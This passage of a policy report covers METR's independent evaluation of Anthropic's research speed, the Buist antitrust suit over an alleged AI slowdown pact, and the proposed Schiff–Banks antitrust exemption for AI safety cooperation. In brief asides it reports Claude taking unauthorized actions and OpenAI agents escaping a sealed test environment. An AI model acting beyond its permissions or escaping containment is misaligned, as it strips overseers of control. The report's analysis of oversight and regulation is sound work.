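Each of these objections has a reasonable reply. A competitor would have no more authority than METR and a much larger conflict of interest. A law could supply the authority, and Amodei's November principles would include embedded evaluators in such a law. More organizations could enter the field if developers had to use them. On independence, METR published a finding that its host is unlikely to have welcomed, given what Amodei had been saying about the need to slow down.

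### The right to publish

An evaluator with full access but no right to publish would help the company but not its rivals or the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes one compromise, in which Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

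Anthropic used the right extensively. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to explain without revealing what they covered.

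The stated reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors. The redactions also limited how much competitively sensitive information could reach them. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning against its evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgment where they would once have relied on Anthropic's. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) notes that Amodei himself admitted, about Anthropic's long safety reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic still chose much of what METR's report omitted, though readers at least learned that something important was missing.

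In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed standards that would leave less to each company's discretion. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and anyone moving between an auditor and a company it audits would have to wait for a period first. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own tests and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted version.

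They also defined four levels of assurance, so that readers could tell how much to trust an audit. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, which they considered the best of existing practice. The second level, which they recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organization. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they thought the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible.

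METR's work at Anthropic went well beyond testing a public model, and its access resembled that of the second level of assurance. But Anthropic supplied the internal data, and a company that wanted to cheat on a promised slowdown could supply misleading data. So a rival deciding whether to slow down would want the fourth level, which does not exist. Brundage and colleagues also proposed an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Three people credited on the paper work at METR, so METR has helped design standards that others may use to judge it.

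### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR published its findings on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup, which is consistent with Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it.

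The finding does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. In September the company had committed only to embedded evaluators, and Amodei had presented limits on pace as something for the industry to arrange together. The estimate also cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down a little in late September. It compares 2026 with 2025, and its data ran from mid-August to late October, so about four of the 11 weeks came before the essay.

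It does show that Anthropic, the company calling most prominently for a slower pace, had been speeding up on this measure. Competitors who read the report would have had little reason to slow down for Anthropic's sake. They would also have learned about the speedup from a source other than Anthropic, which is what Amodei wanted evaluators to make possible.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide.

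The plaintiffs' only claim is that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs treat slower improvement as a restriction of both output and quality. If a court accepted that description and found an agreement, it might condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, the engineers' case of 1978 would make it difficult to defend the agreement on safety grounds.

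The plaintiffs therefore do not need to attack the companies' motives. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not allege the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements among profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous, a view close to Karpf's.

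### Public statements as evidence of an agreement

The Buist plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas price-fixing plaintiffs usually look for secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies of Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They quote Amodei's remark that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Altman's statement two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

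The plaintiffs also rely on what was said about a waiver. Amodei had written that certain conversations would need one, and no waiver existed. Altman nevertheless announced that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs infer that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence, because it describes something the companies were doing together, while the other statements mostly express opinions.

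The companies' strongest answer is that none of these statements contains a promise to slow down. Altman's definite commitment on September 12 was to admit evaluators. That does not reduce output, and Amodei had described it as something each company could do alone. When Altman declined to wait for an exemption, he was referring to "the work of providing this confidence", which could easily mean evaluators and safety standards. Nobody named a rate of progress, a date, a model to delay or a penalty. A court does not require a detailed contract, but it does need grounds to believe that the companies committed to a common course.

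According to Felstead, commitment, notice and verification would prove a pause agreement. The plaintiffs have little evidence of any of them, which makes the alleged pact harder to prove. A pact without them would also be rather ineffective, since no company could tell whether the others were slowing down.

The evidence differs from company to company. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI, and Musk's reply amounts to approval of an essay. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Those words match the staff petition, which asked the US government to act. Competitors may lobby the government together, so the petition is weak evidence of an illegal agreement.

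The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. What the group discussed could decide the case. If its members compared release schedules, or discussed how long each would hold back a model, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger claim. If they were planning a standards body or comparing safeguards, the companies could argue that the rule of reason applies and that customers benefit. The plaintiffs have no confidential witnesses, internal documents or minutes, but they could demand such records from the companies if the judge let the case proceed.

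### Joint or separate decisions

Several of the companies' known delays have other explanations. Before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI postponed Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards. Anthropic had paused some training by September 1, after Claude took unauthorized actions. On September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a sealed test environment. Each company had reason to stop and fix these problems, whatever its competitors did.

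The plaintiffs could reply that a company with good reasons to delay can still make an illegal agreement to do so. A developer that would have paused for two weeks on its own might pause for six if it knew its rivals would wait. The agreement would then have caused the extra four weeks, and the original reason for the pause would be no defense. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that the company had received that assurance and paused longer because of it.

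The companies might also warn that the plaintiffs' theory would discourage executives from publicly endorsing a competitor's safety proposal. Governments, employees and customers have an interest in hearing whether OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about a danger. But if public statements could never count as an agreement, companies could arrange a slowdown through the press. A judge may therefore look closely at whether the executives were speaking to the public or giving one another assurances.

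### Whether subscribers lost anything

Subscription prices did not rise, but the plaintiffs argue that people pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. In a hypothetical case where an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less a month to each of 10 million people for six months, the loss would be $60 million, or $180 million after trebling.

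The plaintiffs would have difficulty proving that one dollar. They would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, in an industry whose rate of progress changes from year to year. They would also have to separate the effect of any agreement from delays for ordinary safety reasons. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, although a model takes months to develop. They concede that any effect had not yet reached the products, but say that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

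An injunction may suit the plaintiffs' case better than damages, because it is meant to prevent future harm. They would still need to prove an agreement that the judge could forbid. An order could bar the companies from coordinating, but each could still slow down on its own.

METR's November report helps Anthropic on this point. It is hard to argue that subscribers got slower improvement when Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as the year before. The plaintiffs could respond that progress would have been even faster without the agreement, and the report does not rule that out. Much of the evidence that might help settle the question is in passages Anthropic redacted, and the plaintiffs may ask the court to order the company to produce it.

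### Where the case stands

As of October 3, all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded, according to Levine. OpenAI's response was due on October 14, and the other three companies' responses were due a day later. The judge had not certified a class, and there was no settlement. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins has scheduled the first case conference for December 23, 2026.

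## Legal routes for cooperation on AI safety

The subscribers who sued in the Buist case accept that AI companies may ask Congress for an antitrust exemption. On July 23, 2026, eight weeks before the suit, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation among AI developers, including agreements to delay a model. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December. For now, companies that want to cooperate have to rely on older and weaker protections.

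### Six risks

Senators Adam Schiff of California and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and Representatives Bob Latta of Ohio and George Whitesides of California introduced it in the House. It would protect cooperation only on these risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization one of them controls, steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
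2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, an auditor, a government agency or another responsible party to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
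5. AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Someone gains unauthorized access to AI, for example by copying a model's weights or planting a backdoor, and this either benefits one of the four countries or creates a substantial risk of another danger on the list.

The bill's list leaves out many ordinary safety problems. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, their work on scheming and on help with weapons would have fitted the list fairly well, but their tests of hallucination, flattery and mathematics tutoring would not have. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusions can do serious harm, but the bill would not cover two companies sharing information about that problem.

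### Sharing, assistance and delay

The first of the bill's two protections covers the exchange of information and assistance. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a large developer could lend a small one the computing power to run a difficult test. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. One such control would be to keep the reviewers of a competitor's model away from product work.

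The second protection covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. This is a much larger change to the law, because such agreements restrict output and a court might otherwise condemn them per se.

The bill's protection for sharing does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, but these exclusions do not apply to its protection for delays. If two developers agreed to sell a new model only to trusted customers for two months, the customers they turned away might call the agreement a boycott. The developers could answer that they were limiting the release of a dangerous model, which the bill allows.

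In both cases, safety must be the "exclusive purpose" of the cooperation, which the bill defines as allowing no more than an insubstantial part of it to serve any other purpose. Companies rarely act for a single reason, so much would depend on how strictly judges read that definition.

### Proof, notice and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company that had been sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. Just Security lists this among the safeguards that make abuse of the bill highly unlikely. It also makes the protection slower and more expensive to use, because a judge usually cannot decide why a company did something without seeing its internal documents and hearing its witnesses. An honest developer might spend years in court before winning.

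Before starting a coordinated delay, companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay may last. The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only in connection with an injunction. Secrecy makes sense while a fault is still dangerous, but the bill does not end it once the companies have fixed the fault, so customers might never learn that two competitors had agreed to hold back a product.

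The attorney general could ask a court to stop cooperation that violated antitrust law. The companies' defense would fail if they could not prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that the cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall, however sincere the companies were. An administration that opposed a slowdown could use the second ground against almost any long pause by arguing that the pause gave Chinese developers time to catch up and so worsened the first risk on the list. The administration would still have to persuade a judge. The exception applies only to injunctions, so companies that had acted in good faith would not owe damages for the time before the order.

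### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The bill's sponsors took its structure from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about hacking attempts because their lawyers warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC tried to reassure them with a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Doubts remained, so Congress passed the act 20 months later.

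Just Security concedes that the 2015 act may not have changed much about what was lawful, and credits it mainly with making the law clearer. The act is therefore a good precedent for the new bill's protection for sharing, most of which is probably lawful already. It is a weaker precedent for the bill's protection for coordinated delays, because the agencies have never said that competitors may generally agree to hold back their products.

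| | Cybersecurity act of 2015 | AI bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyber threats and defenses against them | Six risks from AI |
| Protected cooperation | Sharing and assistance | Sharing, assistance, and agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Exchanges it expressly does not permit | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs |
| Other laws | Also overrides some other legal barriers to sharing | Changes antitrust law only |
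| Duration | Expires unless Congress renews it | No expiry date |

The shorter list of forbidden exchanges suits the bill's aims. Companies must compare information about suspicious customers to trace distillation across several services, and they must discuss future plans to coordinate a delay. But customer lists and release plans are also competitively sensitive. The bill changes only antitrust law, so privacy rules could still prevent some sharing.

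Congress extended the older act in February 2026, but only through the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A draft AI bill in the House would extend it through fiscal 2035. ArcaMax reports that a longer renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares the act's initials. An AI exemption that Congress had to renew regularly could be stalled by a similar dispute, and companies would hesitate to build a lasting program on it.

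### The attempt through the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill almost every year, so legislators often try to attach other measures to it. Schiff and Banks proposed an amendment to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 ten days before they introduced their own bill (Congressional Record, July 13, 2026). Latta had proposed a very similar text in the House in June (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

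The June and July amendments protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, so a plaintiff could have argued that companies were free to discuss a pause but not to agree on one. The July 23 bill closed that gap by expressly covering agreements. It also listed distillation among the ways a foreign country might acquire AI, and removed harm to "national economic security" from the description of the risk to infrastructure.

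Latta's amendment would have given the government more control than the later bill does. Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the attorney general, and either could have gone to court. The companies would have lost their protection if the FTC or the attorney general determined that they were acting in bad faith or restricting competition unreasonably. The later bill leaves out the FTC and requires the attorney general to convince a judge.

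*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions. The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. The chambers still had to agree on a final text, and no outlet appears to have reported that it will include the exemption. The separate AI bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, and its House counterpart went to the House Judiciary Committee.

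### What companies can use now

Until Congress acts, companies can choose among several routes, none of which would safely cover an agreed pause.

| Route | Speed | Protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | Often months | States whether the department currently intends to sue | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | Similar assurance from the FTC | Same limits, and the FTC can withdraw it |
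| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Companies file within 90 days of signing | Rule of reason, and actual instead of treble damages | Needs a written agreement; excludes output restrictions |
| Standards body | Usually slow | Courts generally apply the rule of reason | Members can misuse it against a competitor |
| Official guidelines | Immediate once published | Show how the agencies would analyze a plan | None in force since December 2024; would not bind private plaintiffs |

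The Justice Department normally publishes requests for business review letters along with its replies, so the public would learn more about the cooperation than under the Schiff–Banks bill, whose notices would be secret. The companies might dislike that, particularly if they had to describe how they test unreleased models.

The research act gives the most useful protection against private suits. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a well-drafted agreement on joint safety testing could qualify. If customers proved losses of $100 million, companies that had filed a notification would owe $100 million instead of $300 million, plus legal costs. But the act does little for an engineer who finds a jailbreak and wants to call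 a counterpart at another company. Just Security points out that such contacts often have no formal contract behind them, so there is nothing to file.

Congress later extended the limit on damages to standards bodies that file a notification, but not to the companies that take part in them. A future AI standards body could therefore be better protected than OpenAI or Google would be for their own conduct inside it.

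### The missing guidelines

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published by the Justice Department and the FTC in 2000, described how the agencies would judge joint projects and included "safety zones" for those they would normally leave alone. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete closely with it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have been too large for the first, but for the second they could have cited Google, Meta and SpaceXAI as the three competing efforts. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines would not have protected an agreement to pause AI development.

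The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected current law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead takes his vote as a sign that the present commission may be willing to write new guidelines.

When the agencies requested public comments in February 2026, RAND, the Law Reform Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked for guidance on AI safety. In April, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Neither agency appears to have published a draft since, and antitrust experts were still asking for one in November.

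New guidelines would be quicker to write and easier to correct than a law. But they would have done little to prevent the Buist lawsuit, because they would not bind private plaintiffs or judges.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no antitrust exemption specifically for AI safety. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions in Article 101(3). The agreement must produce benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of them, impose no unnecessary restrictions and leave enough competition. A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 percent, but generally not those that limit output. Companies can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new questions.

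British law has a similar prohibition and similar conditions for exemption. The Competition and Markets Authority gives informal advice on environmental agreements, and does not expect to fine companies that discussed their plans with it openly and followed its advice. It appears to offer nothing comparable for AI safety, although the same approach could work there. Customers who sue in Europe or Britain can normally recover only their actual losses.

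An American exemption would not protect a company in either place. If two developers agreed to delay a model worldwide, European customers would wait too, and the Commission could investigate even if American law allowed the delay.

### Arguments for an exemption

Felstead is mainly concerned that doubt about the law deters cooperation that courts would uphold. A company bears the cost of lawyers and possible lawsuits, while most of the safety benefit goes to the public. Felstead would amend the research act to cover output restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The discovery of a dangerous capability might trigger such a restriction, and the process would be transparent, limited in time and open to review. The amendment would be stricter than the Schiff–Banks bill, which allows secret delays of any length. If Congress kept the rest of the act as it is, companies would also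 still be judged under the rule of reason and be liable for actual damages.

The Law Reform Institute helped the sponsors with their bill, and the people who developed its earlier proposal wrote the Just Security article. The article gives an example of useful cooperation that doesn't involve stopping AI. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release, and officials had reportedly considered 90. A developer that volunteered 90 days by itself would give its competitors a 60-day advantage. If all the leading developers agreed to 90 days, none would fall behind the others, but without an antitrust exemption their agreement to delay sales might be illegal.

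Supporters differ about what the bill is for. Senator Banks's office (2026) presents it as a way to stay ahead of China. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, quoted by Senator Schiff's office (2026), also mentions serious loss of control and says that when companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good argument even for people who doubt that antitrust law is the main obstacle, because if companies still shared little after Congress protected them, the public would know they had other reasons.

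### Arguments against it

Three days after Amodei published his September essay, Ferguson spoke about exemptions at Georgetown University. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would protect established companies from newcomers, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

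Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar charge from the administration (a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from an established business). It adds that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. David Sacks objects to safety scrutiny of open models out of the same concern. Two Senate Republicans apparently also rejected an exemption on the day Ferguson spoke, according to a blog post by Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*.

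The Schiff–Banks bill only partly answers these critics. Small developers could use its protections as freely as large ones, but it would not require large developers to include them. The two leading companies could share warnings only with each other, and a startup would not learn of a fault until somebody exploited it. However, the bill is much narrower than the exemption Law360 describes, and it imposes no regulation that would burden newcomers.

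Much of the opposition concerns a slowdown rather than sharing warnings. The administration itself wanted companies to work together against distillation. Congress could therefore pass the protection for sharing without the one for delays. That would satisfy some critics of the bill, but it would also remove the part that matters most to people who want a verified slowdown.

### Talks without an exemption

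*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks that companies could use until Washington provides better leadership. In general, competitors can make such talks safer by fixing the agenda in advance, keeping minutes, having an antitrust lawyer present and inviting a government official to observe. These precautions help if the talks are about safeguards. They would not make it lawful to agree on a release date, and a plaintiff could use the minutes as evidence of such an agreement.

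Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought that a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another argued that the leading developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate AI in advance instead of trusting them to cooperate. Others doubted that Congress could write a good exemption, because politics might distort it and new technology might soon make it obsolete. One of them pointed out that agencies can withdraw or amend bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

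The Chamber published the answers without names, and they are informed opinions, not a representative survey. The question was also only about slower or coordinated releases, so an expert who opposed an exemption for those might still have supported one for sharing details of a jailbreak. At least one respondent would have accepted an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing that competition would otherwise erode gradually.

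### One danger, handled in different ways

Suppose companies A and B each have an unreleased model, and want to know whether either would help someone make a biological weapon.

Two rival AI companies, A and B, might begin by testing each other's safety claims. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, since neither company has promised to limit or delay sales. If they sign a written agreement, they can file notice of it under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to limit any antitrust damages to actual losses. If they planned to repeat the tests every year, they could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The main remaining risk is that A's testers learn when B will launch a product and tell their colleagues.

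The Schiff–Banks bill would cover these tests, but relying on it could conflict with a defense under the rule of reason. For that defense, A and B would want to show that they published the results partly to help customers compare products, while the bill would require them to show that safety was their only substantial purpose. If A and B also tested for hallucination, which is not a covered risk, they should probably do so under a separate agreement.

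A and B could instead each hire the same auditor. This carries little antitrust risk unless each client must stop work when the other's model fails, as in Alaga and Schuett's version. A court might treat that requirement as an output restriction. The companies could reduce that risk by letting the auditor set the criteria without consulting them about their launch plans. A business review letter would be worth the wait here, since they could describe the whole scheme before it began. The research act would cover at most the testing.

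Under the bill, the auditor's warnings could count as protected sharing, but the duty to stop would need advance notice describing a specific risk. A and B won't know what the auditor will find when they sign their contracts, so a general notice about biological weapons might not be enough. They would be wise to send a second notice after a failed test, before anyone stops work.

Finally, suppose A's model fails, and the companies agree that neither will release a comparable model for 60 days while they improve their safeguards. Under present law this agreement is an output restriction on its face, and neither the research act nor a standards body would protect it. Subscribers could sue even if the Justice Department wrote that it did not intend to. A and B would face less legal risk if they took the test results to the government together and asked it to order the delay, or if A published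 a warning and each company then made its own decision. Neither course assures A that B will wait.

With the bill in force, A and B could notify the department and begin the pause the same day. But if B could not have released its model for the first 45 days anyway, because a new data center was late, a plaintiff would say that B joined the pause to keep A from getting ahead. B would have to prove otherwise, and it could lose the case because of a single email from its sales department about the lucky timing.
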